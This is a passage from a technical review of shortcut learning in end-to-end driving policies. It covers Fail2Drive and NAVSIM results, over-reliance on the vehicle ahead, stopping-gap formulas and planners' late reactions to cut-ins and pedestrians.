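An earlier shortcut came from the way CARLA policies receive their route. Many get target points, positions in the centre of the lane that are about 30 metres apart on average. The expert's path always passes through them. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) compared a version of TransFuser trained with these points to one trained with commands such as "turn right". The version with target points completed 84 percent of its routes on average and never strayed far from the route, while the version with commands completed 56 percent and strayed far from the route 0.86 times per kilometre.

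When Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane, the planned path led straight to the nearest target point. This brought the car back to the centre of its lane if the point was close, but if the point lay beyond a bend, the path cut the corner into the opposing lane. The shortcut therefore made the policy look better at recovering from its own errors than it was, as the accurate navigation route did for the retrained openpilot model.

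Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) found in *LEAD* that the shortcut persisted in TransFuser++. When the target point lay in the next lane, the policy steered sharply toward it and ignored traffic and obstacles. The researchers changed how the network processes target points and gave it three at a time instead of one. The driving score on Longest6 v2, a benchmark of 36 CARLA routes about two kilometres long, rose from 34 to 42. But the car left its route more often, because it no longer steered sharply back to the target points.

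### Experts that know more than the policy

PDM-Lite's privileged information can also lead a camera policy to learn shortcuts. For example, when PDM-Lite brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the policy may learn to brake for the van.

Nguyen and colleagues modified the PDM-Lite expert so that it ignores road users outside the policy's camera view, drives more slowly in darkness and heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming vehicles when turning across their path. They then trained the same TransFuser++ network on the same amount of data from the new expert. The network's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2 and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive. Both experts scored 73 on Longest6 v2, so the policy improved because the new expert was easier to imitate, not because it drove better.

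The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from fewer shortcuts and how much from wider safety margins. Hidden causes should matter less in recordings of human driving, because human drivers, like the policy, cannot see through parked vans. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to such recordings.

### Reactions tied to familiar obstacles

Repeated scenarios create shortcuts even when the policy receives the same information as the expert. Gerstenecker and colleagues edited a CARLA construction site, which normally consists of a large warning sign with cones behind it. When they moved the site to the opposite lane or to the right of the ego vehicle's lane, PlanT 2.0 still planned a path as if the site blocked the way. When they removed the cones and left the sign in the lane, the planner did not avoid it. The planner needed the cones to be present to react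 to the site, and their position relative to the lane had little effect on the plan.

In Fail2Drive, Gerstenecker and colleagues repeated such edits in complete drives. The table gives the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, separately for the unchanged and changed routes. SimLingo is a vision-language model that drives from one front camera.

| Change to the construction site | Policy | Unchanged | Changed |
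|---|---|---|---|
| Cones removed | PlanT 2.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Warning sign removed | TransFuser++ | 33.2 | 0.0 |
| Warning sign removed | SimLingo | 75.7 | 56.1 |

All three policies learned from PDM-Lite, yet they depend on different parts of the construction site. The researchers suggest that TransFuser++ had learned the sign's lidar pattern, because SimLingo, which has no lidar, lost much less. The evidence for TransFuser++ is weaker than for PlanT 2.0. A harmonic mean of 33 implies that it completed at most a third of the unchanged routes without an infraction, so its score had little room to fall. The results also come from few routes, since Fail2Drive averages about six pairs per class and divides the construction class among several edits.

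The policies did even worse with unfamiliar obstacles, which were large objects in the lane, clearly visible to camera and lidar. TransFuser++ scored 22.8 on these routes, while PlanT 2.0, SimLingo and the six-camera HiP-AD scored between 11 and 12. Many of the objects came from the same source as CARLA's standard ones, so an unfamiliar graphic style is unlikely to explain the failures. In one example, the obstacle stood out in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the policy did not detect it as an object. Missed detections therefore account for some of these crashes, although they did not cause most of the crashes in NeuroNCAP.

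Policies also relied on how familiar objects are usually placed. CARLA's standard scenario always parks the car that blocks the lane at the same angle. When the researchers turned the car, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often still detected it at the usual angle. TransFuser++ sometimes avoided the car despite this error.

The four policies that did well on unchanged routes (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0) scored 33.6 percent lower on average when steering around changed obstacles. Percentage changes mean little for the weaker policies. For example, UniAD's score in this category rose by 84 percent, but only to 13.0.

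### No fallback for a blocked road

Fail2Drive's behavioral category tests actions that the training data rarely or never show, such as staying behind pedestrians who walk along the lane, whereas avoiding an obstacle requires a maneuver the expert has demonstrated. The four stronger policies' harmonic means fell by an average of 53.6 percent in this category, with drops ranging from 43.9 percent for TransFuser++ to 64.2 percent for SimLingo.

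In the blocked-road scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road for 60 seconds, and a policy only has to stop and wait. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5 percent, although it receives the true positions of objects. TransFuser++ lost the least, 26.7 percent, but did not stop reliably. In one run it correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive on at full speed.

A more extreme version blocks the road with a wall, which in four of five cases carries a large picture of a road. Every policy's score fell from about 100 to zero because every run had an infraction. Some camera policies treated the picture as a continuation of the road, and SimLingo described a vehicle in it. The picture does not explain all the failures, because PlanT 2.0 receives no images and the policies also failed on the one route without a picture of a road.

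Every obstacle in the training data could be passed, so the rules "change lane at an obstacle" and "do not drive into occupied space" predicted the same actions. Only the second rule works on a blocked road. In one run, SimLingo reacted to a wall by changing lanes and crashed into it. In other cases, policies followed their lane.

The 53.6 percent figure does not measure shortcuts alone, because the unchanged routes for a blocked road contain no obstacle. It is also debatable whether a policy that fails to take an action absent from every demonstration has learned a shortcut or just lacks data. But these policies had already learned to stop for red lights and stationary vehicles, so they knew the necessary action and failed to apply it in a new situation.

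### Which vehicles break the right of way

In CARLA's standard scenarios, only emergency vehicles cross a junction when the ego vehicle has priority. Fail2Drive replaces them with ordinary cars. Collisions increased noticeably for SimLingo and PlanT 2.0, which had apparently learned to associate this behavior only with emergency vehicles.

PlanT 2.0 has a separate input class for emergency vehicles, which may have encouraged this. Gerstenecker and colleagues also changed the expert so it would not cross ahead of an approaching emergency vehicle, even when it had time. In the resulting data, vehicle type probably predicts braking better than arrival time does.

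The expectation that ordinary cars always yield matters in adversarial traffic because the adversaries are usually ordinary cars. In one of KING's collision clusters, the ego vehicle did not brake when crossing traffic failed to yield. This shortcut would produce the same crash, but the cause in that study may have been different because its policies had no separate class for emergency vehicles.

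### Changes that most policies handled

Policies performed much better when they only had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. In this category, which includes animals in place of pedestrians and partly covered stop signs, the four stronger policies lost 7.2 percent on average. Covered signs did not affect three of them. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6 to 33 percent of scenarios because it stopped too far from the line, though it still recognized the signs. The policies had therefore learned some braking cues that extend beyond the exact objects in their training data. The 7.2 percent also includes the right-of-way test, and some policies have a larger weakness than this average suggests.

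Most policies also ignored objects that required no reaction, such as a construction site beside the road, a crowd on the pavement, or a picture of a child on a bus stop. The harmonic mean rose by 4.1 percent for HiP-AD and fell by 2.2 percent for TransFuser++, 5.9 percent for SimLingo, and 13.7 percent for PlanT 2.0. PlanT 2.0 swerved for a construction site in an adjacent lane and for a mailbox on the centre line, where a construction site would have had cones. SimLingo sometimes slowed and prepared to change lanes for the construction site, but usually drove on.

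Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a model with an ability if a shortcut would explain the same result. A policy that followed its lane and ignored every unfamiliar object would score well on ignoring irrelevant objects and badly on blocked roads. TransFuser++ had the highest score for ignoring irrelevant objects, 93.7, but avoided few unfamiliar obstacles in its lane. Its score may partly reflect a failure to detect or react to unfamiliar objects. That failure does not explain why it ignored construction sites beside the road, because it had seen such sites in training.

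The choice of tests also affects the ranking. Gerstenecker and colleagues had already found that PlanT 2.0 depends on cones when they designed Fail2Drive. PlanT 2.0's overall drop of 25.0 percent, the largest of the seven policies, may therefore partly reflect tests aimed at its known weaknesses.

### Newer policies on the same routes

Policies with higher benchmark scores still score lower on the changed routes. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them with the earlier ones. The policy BLUE is SimLingo with a small added network that determines when the model should generate text before it acts. TFv6 is the successor to TransFuser++ that Nguyen and colleagues trained on their modified expert. The table gives harmonic means over all Fail2Drive routes.

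| Policy | Unchanged | Changed | Drop (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5 |
| SimLingo | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1 |
| BLUE | 84.8 | 65.6 | 22.7 |
| BevAD | 85.3 | 74.9 | 12.2 |
| TFv6 | 91.7 | 74.8 | 18.4 |
| BridgeDrive | 93.3 | 78.3 | 16.0 |
| Extended PDM-Lite (expert) | 96.3 | 94.6 | 1.7 |

TFv6 drives better than TransFuser++ on both sets of routes, but its relative drop is slightly larger. We would expect this if repeated scenarios cause much of the gap, because an expert that is easier to imitate does not add new obstacles or blocked roads to the training data. However, TFv6 also has a different network design and more training data, so the comparison is not controlled.

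### Whether the shortcuts are specific to CARLA

Some of these shortcuts clearly depend on CARLA, since real construction sites vary and ordinary cars on real roads also break the right of way. Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that some of PlanT 2.0's failures may be specific to CARLA's scenarios or to PDM-Lite. But large and varied datasets can also contain shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues argue that collecting more data rarely removes them, because many come from regularities in the world, such as cows usually standing on grass.

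Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, looked for such opportunities in benchmarks built from real recordings. They took DrivoR, one of the camera-based planners in the LaWanle study, and replaced its view of the current scene with stored image features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. These memories can show the road layout and whether a place is usually busy, but not where other vehicles are now or whether a light is red. The planner also received a navigation command and the car's current motion. The researchers retrained it to use the memories and compared it with versions that had cameras and versions that had neither cameras nor memories.

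| Test | Cameras | Memories | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, version 1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| HUGSIM | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| RealEngine, safety test | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |

On NAVSIM, a planner that received no information about the traffic scored almost as well as one that did. Löwens and colleagues attribute this to the car's recorded speed and acceleration, which the planner receives at the start of each test. If the human driver was already braking for a red light, these values show that the car is slowing down. Having memorized the crosswalk ahead, the planner then continues braking for the four seconds that are scored. The planner also drove cautiously where traffic was usually dense, which avoided many conflicts.

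The high scores do not seem to come from memorizing test locations. The camera-based planner's score on NAVSIM version 2 scenes in Pittsburgh rose from 39.0 to 42.7 when that city was excluded from the training data.

Memories were much less useful when the planner had to respond to other road users over a longer drive. Bench2Drive scenarios start from a standstill, so the car's initial motion provides no clues. RealEngine, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, has a safety test that adds road users to recorded scenes. In that test, the planner with memories did worse than the one with neither source, mainly because of collisions. HUGSIM is also a closed-loop test, but the gap there was small, possibly because the scenarios used came from only 12 routes, most of them straight.

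The study shows that a planner can do well on NAVSIM without seeing the traffic. It does not show that camera-based planners ignore traffic, since they may respond to other vehicles but gain little because the benchmark seldom requires it. Still, a planner could use the same kind of shortcut as in PlanT 2.0, because the car's own motion reveals a decision the expert has already made. The expert in NAVSIM is a human driver, so this kind of cue does not depend on CARLA or a rule-based expert.

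Repeated layouts also let the planner succeed without seeing the traffic. It completed 21 of Bench2Drive's 220 routes without an infraction, including all five in which a vehicle merges from a highway on-ramp. It passed those five because it had learned to always slow down before the merge.

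## Over-reliance on the vehicle ahead

The ego vehicle must respond to the vehicle ahead (the leader), but a policy relies on the leader too much if it uses the leader's behavior in place of things the leader does not determine, such as the color of a traffic light, or if it assumes that every leader brakes as gently as those in the recordings. It may then copy the leader when the leader's action is wrong for the ego vehicle, or follow too closely to stop when the leader brakes hard. A policy that has learned to follow only vehicles may also lack a rule for other slow road users, such as pedestrians walking along the lane.

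### Why the leader predicts the expert's speed

In dense traffic, the expert can't drive faster than the vehicle ahead for long and rarely has a reason to drive much slower, so that vehicle's speed nearly determines the expert's. The factors Samsami and colleagues selected to predict the expert's speed mainly described the vehicles in front. Most recorded driving is also uneventful. In *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025) found that vehicles in nuPlan, a large collection of real driving logs, mostly keep their lane and make simple speed changes.

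The vehicle ahead is often easier to see than the reason both cars slow down. It is large and close, while a traffic light covers few pixels in a camera image and a van can hide a pedestrian. Suppose an expert stops at 100 red lights in heavy traffic and is first in line at 10 of them. A policy that only matches the speed of the vehicle ahead agrees with the expert at the other 90 without detecting a light. Because the light makes both cars brake, these 90 stops do not show whether the expert was responding to the light or to the vehicle ahead.

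A policy that relies too heavily on the vehicle ahead could follow it through a red light. This resembles the copycat problem, except that the policy repeats another driver's action instead of its own previous action.

Crash counts cannot show whether a policy copies the speed of the vehicle ahead, because a policy that did so exactly and without delay would never hit that vehicle. Rear-end collisions were in one of KING's two most common clusters, but they show only that the ego vehicle did not stop in time.

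### The gap needed for a hard stop

Suppose both cars drive at speed v and the ego vehicle starts to brake τ seconds after the leader. The ego vehicle travels vτ + v²/(2b_ego) before it stops, where b_ego is its deceleration, and the leader travels v²/(2b_lead). If the leader brakes at least as hard as the ego vehicle, the gap has to cover the difference:

gap = vτ + (v²/2)(1/b_ego − 1/b_lead)

At 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a delay of 0.5 seconds, a gap of 7.5 metres, or a time headway of 0.5 seconds, is enough if both cars brake at 4 m/s². If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle still brakes at 4 m/s², the gap must be about 21.6 metres, a headway of 1.44 seconds. With a gap of 7.5 metres, the ego vehicle would hit the leader after about 1.6 seconds at a relative speed of 8 m/s.

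The necessary headway also grows with speed. At 30 m/s, the same delay and braking require a headway of 2.4 seconds, so a policy cannot safely use one headway at all speeds.

Recordings can contain many short gaps and no crashes because the vehicles ahead braked gently or the expert looked past them and saw the queue beyond. A cloned policy can learn to keep short gaps without learning the circumstances that made them safe. In a hand-written driver model, the headway is an explicit setting. For example, the simulated driver described in *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* (2026) has one constant that sets the desired time headway to the vehicle ahead. An engineer can change that constant directly, but changing the headway of a cloned policy usually means changing its demonstrations.

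### Attacks that the ego vehicle can avoid

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, respond to harder braking. Both planners receive the trajectories of other road users instead of sensor data, so missed detections cannot explain their crashes. The scenes come from nuScenes and from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic scenarios that the researchers extended with recordings from US highways.

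They describe each attack in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. For a braking leader, the main conditions in a five-second scene are:

- The leader brakes harder than 3.5 m/s² for one second, starting between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the scene.
- The ego vehicle would hit the leader if it did not react.
- The attack begins, for the purpose of reacting, when the leader's braking exceeds 2 m/s² and stays above it for 0.4 seconds.
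- The ego vehicle keeps its original motion until 0.6 seconds after that moment. From then on it must stay in its lane and behind the leader, without touching anyone.

A program starts from an ordinary scene and changes the leader's motion as little as possible to satisfy the attack conditions, while the ego vehicle keeps its original motion. It then fixes the leader's motion and searches for a response by the ego vehicle that satisfies the safety conditions. When the researchers let the program change both vehicles' motion to satisfy each condition, it met the safety conditions by moving the attacker out of the way. The share of valid scenarios, for braking leaders and cut-ins combined, fell from 71 to 1 percent.

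A scenario counts as avoidable if the response keeps the ego vehicle on the road and out of collisions, not counting those in which another vehicle hits it from behind. Separately written checks test whether the response meets these conditions. The program computes the response using all of the attacker's future motion, information no real driver has, so Zeng and colleagues also tried simply braking in the lane after the 0.6-second delay. This avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenarios of their main comparison and never required a deceleration above 2.0 m/s².

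The program can test both planners on the same scenes because, unlike KING, it does not adapt its attacks to each planner's responses.

### How often the planners failed

Zeng and colleagues tested each planner on 100 avoidable scenarios from each source, mostly ones in which the vehicle ahead braked or another vehicle cut in. They ran each scenario four times and counted a run as a failure if the planner caused a collision or left the drivable area. On nuScenes, Flow Planner failed in 17 percent of runs, compared with 2 percent on the unedited scenes, and Diffusion Planner failed in 6 percent, compared with almost none. On CommonRoad, the failure rate rose from 4 to 18 percent for Flow Planner and from 3 to 13 percent for Diffusion Planner. The CommonRoad rates on unedited scenes are low partly because the researchers had dropped scenes in which Diffusion Planner's initial plan crashed or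 left the road.

On CommonRoad, braking by the vehicle ahead raised Flow Planner's failure rate by 17 percentage points (95 percent interval 3 to 29) and Diffusion Planner's by 12 (4 to 22). Cut-ins raised Flow Planner's rate by 9 points (1 to 18) and Diffusion Planner's by 4 (−3 to 16). The last interval includes zero, so the effect of cut-ins on Diffusion Planner could be due to chance.

These attacks were mild. In the nuScenes scenes with a braking leader, the ego vehicle typically needed to brake at only 0.5 m/s² to avoid the crash. The researchers therefore made the leader brake to a standstill. They also constrained the stopping distance so that the ego vehicle, when it may first react, already needs to brake at more than 4 m/s² to stop behind the leader. They calculated this with the gap formula above, using a response time of 0.8 seconds, leader braking of 4.5 m/s² and a minimum gap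 of 2 metres. In the harder cut-ins, the other vehicle enters the lane and then brakes to a standstill.

The next table compares the harder attacks with the milder attacks on the same cases, not with unedited scenes. Failure rates are percentages, and differences are in percentage points with 95 percent intervals.

| Attack | Planner | Milder | Harder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking leader, CommonRoad (82 cases) | Flow Planner | 14 | 57 | 43 (32 to 52) |
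| | Diffusion Planner | 9 | 28 | 20 (11 to 29) |
| Braking leader, nuScenes (64 cases) | Flow Planner | 13 | 42 | 29 (18 to 38) |
| | Diffusion Planner | 8 | 11 | 3 (0 to 6) |
| Cut-in, nuScenes (62 cases) | Flow Planner | 9 | 58 | 49 (38 to 65) |
| | Diffusion Planner | 2 | 15 | 12 (6 to 20) |

Only the milder version of the cut-in had a smaller effect than a braking leader. When the vehicle that cut in also braked to a standstill, Flow Planner failed about as often as it did behind a hard-braking leader on CommonRoad. The vehicle that cut in had by then become the leader, and every failure in these scenes was a collision with it.

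Collisions in the harder scenes were still avoidable. On nuScenes, the braking needed to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead had a median of 2.0 m/s² and a maximum of 4.0 m/s². These values are lower than the stopping-distance condition suggests because the ego vehicle only has to avoid contact within the five-second scene.

Only the attack changed between the two versions, so the leader's harder braking clearly caused the additional crashes. But the experiment does not show that the planners chose too short a gap. Each run begins with the gap in the original scene, and the leader in the braking scenes starts to brake within two seconds, so a planner has little time to change it. The planners more likely braked too late or too weakly, since a timely response would have avoided the collision. They may have relied on leaders slowing down gently, as most do in recordings, but the experiment does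 not establish that either.

### Headway in the training labels

A second experiment shows more directly where a planner's headway comes from. Zeng and colleagues retrained Diffusion Planner on its original data mixed with generated highway scenarios, in which the ego vehicle's computed response was the label to imitate. They then required the response to keep a headway of 1.5 seconds, starting 0.2 seconds after the attack began. The attacks stayed the same, except in eight of the 1,121 scenarios, for which the program found no acceptable response.

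The table also includes a comparison generator that optimizes a hand-tuned sum of attack and safety terms. Its safety term keeps a distance as soon as the scene starts, before any attack. The headway column gives the median across scenarios of the shortest headway in each label. The failure rates come from 616 critical test scenarios. Progress is the distance driven in ordinary versions of those scenes, as a percentage of the recorded driver's distance.

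| Scenarios added to the training data | Headway (s) | Failures (percent) | Change in progress (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.8 | – |
| Unedited scenes | – | 40.5 | +1.3 |
| Attacks, default response | 0.84 | 34.0 | −1.1 |
| Attacks, 1.5-second condition | 1.51 | 26.7 | −3.7 |
| Attacks, 1.5-second condition and harder braking | 1.41 | 24.2 | −4.2 |
| Comparison generator, 1-second setting | 1.25 | 28.2 | −2.6 |
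| Comparison generator, 1.5-second setting | 1.63 | 21.7 | −4.5 |

With the default response, the attacks lowered the failure rate by only 2.8 points (1.0 to 4.2). The 1.5-second condition lowered it by another 7.3 points (5.3 to 10.1). Raising the comparison generator's headway setting lowered it by a similar amount, 6.5 points (4.8 to 9.3). Zeng and colleagues conclude that the headway in the labels, not the choice of generator, determines the trade-off between fewer failures and slower driving.

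Adding harder braking reduced failures further even though the median headway in the labels fell slightly, so headway is not the only factor. Median braking in those labels is 4.0 m/s², compared with 2.9 m/s² for the default response, which gave the planner examples of a stronger reaction. Labels from the comparison generator at the 1.5-second setting have braking of only 2.0 m/s² but more distance before the attack, and the planner trained on them had the fewest failures.

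The gain over the planner trained without added scenarios may be overstated, because the researchers selected test scenes in which that planner or the original one failed or came close to the attacker. This selection doesn't affect the comparison between headways, which shows that a longer headway in the demonstrations makes this planner safer behind hard-braking vehicles. The comparison also suggests that short gaps in ordinary recordings are one reason cloned planners crash there.

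### Pedestrians walking along the lane

In one Fail2Drive scenario, a small group of pedestrians walks along the ego vehicle's lane, and the policy has to stay behind them or overtake safely. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that policies often drove too close and hit the pedestrians when they paused. HiP-AD sometimes tried to overtake, with mixed success. SimLingo collided in 87 percent of cases, and its harmonic mean fell from 98.50 on the paired routes to 19.68.

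If the ego vehicle has slowed to a walking pace of 1.5 m/s behind pedestrians and one of them stops instantly, the car needs a gap of only about one metre, by the formula above with the same delay and braking at 4 m/s². A long stopping distance therefore cannot explain the collisions unless the car was still driving much faster than the pedestrians.

SimLingo can describe its actions in words, and in these scenes it often described following a car or cyclist that did not exist. In one example, it planned a lower speed but failed to identify the pedestrians and eventually hit them. Gerstenecker and colleagues interpret the descriptions as overfitting to the language in the training data, and conclude that what policies learn about following vehicles does not carry over to other road users.

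The invented vehicle is a striking sign of over-reliance on leaders only if the description reflected the cause of the driving, which tests of similar models give reason to doubt. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasons that four driving models wrote before planning a path. One edit replaced slowing down for speed bumps with accelerating to keep the following distance to a leader.

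One study edited the stated reasoning of four driving models and measured how far the planned path moved, beyond the effect of a harmless rewording. Edits that changed the stated decision moved the path at most 19 percent as much as blanking the cameras did. For two of the models, the average was about 3 percent. SimLingo was not tested, but the results show that a model's stated reason may have little influence on its driving.

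The route pairs do not settle the question either because, as with the blocked roads, the unchanged routes lack the hazard. The drop in score therefore combines the difficulty of following anything slow with that of following something that is not a vehicle. Replacing the pedestrians with an equally slow car would separate the two. Another possible explanation is that pedestrians in CARLA's usual scenarios typically cross the road and leave the lane, so a policy may have learned to slow down briefly and expect the way to clear.

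### Tests that change or remove the leader

Fail2Drive also has a scenario in which the leader brakes suddenly with its brake lights switched off. A policy that relies on the lights would react late, but one that uses distance and speed would be unaffected. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not report this scenario separately. They include it in the category with the 7.2 percent average drop, but the drop in this scenario could be much larger. A separate result for PlanT 2.0 would not be informative anyway, because its input does not include brake lights.

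Removing road users is a more direct test of what a model depends on. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) did this with three kinds of model that forecast vehicle motion from recorded scenes. The models predicted the path of the recording vehicle, much as a cloned planner does, but the test was open loop. Five people viewed each scene and marked the road users that influenced the driver. A road user counted as a cause if at least one person marked it, and on average 13 percent did. The instructions treated the car directly ahead as a true cause, and in a queue of five cars it was the only one that counted.

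The researchers measured error as the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of six predicted paths. Removing the marked road users changed this error by 0.145 metres on average, and removing an equal number of unmarked ones changed it by 0.051 metres. The models therefore depended more on the road users that mattered. But removing all the unmarked ones changed the error by 0.131 metres, which was 25–38 percent of the original error, depending on the model.

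This sensitivity is not necessarily a fault. Under the queue rule, the test removes the cars in front of the leader, and a careful driver watches those cars for early signs of braking. It is harder to defend the predictions that broke the road rules in the map once the surrounding vehicles were gone, which suggest that the models had inferred the drivable road from traffic instead of from the map. Unfamiliarity with emptier scenes may also contribute, since randomly removing stationary road users during training reduced one model's change in error from 0.226 to 0.183 metres.

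Roelofs and colleagues do not report a separate result for the vehicle ahead, and their error measure would make one hard to interpret. When they removed the marked road users, the error fell in 43 percent of examples, even though the recorded driver had reacted to them.

Removing the car ahead from a test scene can also hide a policy's dependence on it. If the ego vehicle is waiting in a queue, the next car still blocks the lane, so the plan may barely change. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) avoids this problem by starting from an empty scene and adding each object on its own. An object's relevance is the average distance between the path planned on the empty road and the path planned with only that object present. Two objects that would each force a stop therefore both receive a high score.

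For three models, Manalu and colleagues erased from camera images the object cited in the model's generated reason for its action, in 104 to 164 instances per model. The model then generated a new reason and path. The new reasons no longer mentioned the erased object, but the path did not always match the new reason. The erased objects included lead vehicles, pedestrians and barriers, and the study gives no separate figures for lead vehicles.

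These experiments show that forecasting and driving models respond when other road users are removed, but not that a policy copies its leader when the leader is wrong. That failure is still inferred from the strong link between a vehicle's speed and its leader's speed in recordings. Testing it would require pairs of scenes with a visible red light, where the leader stops in one scene and drives through in the other.

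## Late and wrong reactions to cut-ins and pedestrians

When a vehicle cuts in or a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the ego vehicle may have only a second or two in which braking can still prevent a collision. A policy can fail to prevent it by detecting the threat late, misjudging where it will go, or braking too late or too gently. Any of these errors can lead to the same crash, so they can't be distinguished by collision rate alone.

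### How much time the ego vehicle has

Suppose another vehicle enters the lane g metres ahead and drives Δv slower than the ego vehicle. During a reaction delay of τ seconds, the gap shrinks by Δvτ. The ego vehicle then has to lose its extra speed within the remaining distance, which requires a deceleration of

b = Δv² / (2(g − Δvτ))

With a gap of 12 metres and a speed difference of 5 m/s, the required braking rises from a gentle 1.3 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds to a firm 2.8 m/s² after 1.5 seconds and an emergency level of 6.3 m/s² after 2 seconds. Without braking, the gap closes after 2.4 seconds.

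A pedestrian in the lane leaves less room for delay, because the car has to lose all its speed. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 12 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead and the car brakes 0.5 seconds late, it travels another 7 metres first and stops about a metre from the pedestrian. If it brakes 1 second late, it hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h.

Researchers who check whether a scenario is solvable often assume delays in this range. Zeng and colleagues used 0.6 seconds, and Seyam and colleagues used 1 second. With either delay, a car could stop for this pedestrian from 40 km/h but not from 50 km/h. So when a parked van could hide someone, the driver has to slow down before anyone is visible.

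### Why the imitation loss underweights rare reactions

Reactions to sudden threats make up very little of the training data. Seyam and colleagues cite an estimate that safety-critical interactions account for less than 0.03 percent of real driving time, or about one second per hour. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) attributes the copycat problem to the rarity of moments when the expert reacts to an event.

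The rarity of dangerous cases does the most harm when the policy cannot distinguish them from harmless ones. Suppose 100 recorded moments look alike to the policy, each with a car in the next lane drifting slightly toward the ego vehicle's lane. The expert brakes at 6 m/s² in five of them, perhaps because it has privileged information that the car is about to cut in, and does not brake in the other 95.

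If the policy brakes at b in all 100 moments, its average absolute error is

0.95b + 0.05(6 − b) = 0.3 + 0.9b

which is smallest at b = 0. As in the red-light example, the policy learns the median action, which here is not to brake. A squared error again favors the average, 0.3 m/s². That is less than a quarter of the braking needed in the cut-in above, even after a delay of only 0.5 seconds.

The same arithmetic can make a policy react late instead of never. As the other car moves further across, the share of similar moments in which the expert brakes might rise from 5 to 30 and then to 60 percent. A policy trained with the absolute error starts to brake only once the share passes 50 percent. One trained with the squared error brakes at 0.3, then 1.8, then 3.6 m/s², so it starts earlier but always brakes less hard than the expert does. A careful driver would brake gently at the first sign,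 because a needless tap on the brake does far less harm than a crash, but the loss does not account for that difference.

### Choosing among several trajectories

A planner that outputs several trajectories, such as DiffusionDrive or SparseDrive, can propose one that brakes hard and another that continues, rather than averaging them. But the car can follow only one. If the planner learned its scores from the same recordings, it may correctly give the braking trajectory a probability of 5 percent and then execute the one that continues.

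Li and colleagues tested how much depends on this choice. Their planner combines paths and speed profiles from a fixed set. In the training data, the closest combination was within 0.06 metres of the expert's trajectory in half of the frames and within 0.23 metres in 99 percent. The set therefore almost always contained a suitable response. Driving alone, the planner scored 57.6 on 85 CARLA routes from V2Xverse, a benchmark for cars that exchange information with roadside sensors.

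The researchers then added a selector, a program that checks the candidates against several possible futures for each road user. It estimates the probability that candidate c remains free of collisions for four seconds as

P(c) = Πᵢ [ 1 − eᵢ + eᵢ Σₘ wᵢₘ sᵢₘ(c) ]

Here eᵢ is the probability that road user i exists, wᵢₘ is the probability of its possible future m, and sᵢₘ(c) is 1 if candidate c avoids that future and 0 if it does not. The car normally follows the planner's own choice if P is at least 0.7. Otherwise it takes the candidate most similar to that choice among those that pass.

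Suppose the car in the next lane exists with probability 0.9 and, if it exists, has a 0.4 probability of cutting into the planned path. The probability that it does not cut in is P = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, and the selector rejects the plan even though the car is more likely to stay in its lane. A policy that copies the most common action would drive on.

Using only the ego vehicle's own detections, the selector raised the driving score from 57.6 to 62.9. Better reactions may not explain the whole gain, because the selector also restarts a car that has stopped unnecessarily, and Li and colleagues ran each version only once. When they added the selector to SparseDriveV2, an existing planner, with the restarting rule switched off, the score still rose by 9.2 points (95 percent interval 2.0 to 17.0) on 45 Bench2Drive routes with crossings and junctions. Both results suggest that planners often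 have a better trajectory available than the one they execute.

The selector depends on accurate forecasts. Their average error was 0.5 metres over the first two seconds but 2 metres at four seconds, more than half a lane width. A selector that rejected every candidate with any chance of a collision would therefore reject most moving candidates near a junction. Tolerating a 30 percent risk keeps the car moving, but the selector then does not respond to a cut-in that has a 20 percent probability. When the researchers replaced the learned forecasts by assuming that everyone keeps a constant velocity, the share of supposedly risk-free trajectories that hit someone rose from 2.8 to 8.9 percent.

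### Parked cars that pull out

PlanT 2.0 instead reacts to cut-ins too early, and then wrongly. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that the planner predicts braking before the parked car has moved. Its waypoints cover the next two seconds, so the training targets already show the expert slowing down while the other car is still parked. The arrangement of parked cars is also unique to this scenario, so the planner can predict the cut-in from it.

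Early braking is a problem because CARLA uses the ego vehicle's speed to decide when the parked car pulls out. A slower approach delays the car, so the ego vehicle can get closer to it while it is still parked than the expert ever did.

To find out what the planner does there, the researchers manually moved the ego vehicle toward the parked car in one scene. Down to about 6 metres, the predicted speed fell as the gap shrank, as it should. Below 6 metres, the predicted speed jumped to 36 km/h, on a path that leads into the parked car once it pulls out. At that speed the ego vehicle covers 6 metres in 0.6 seconds.

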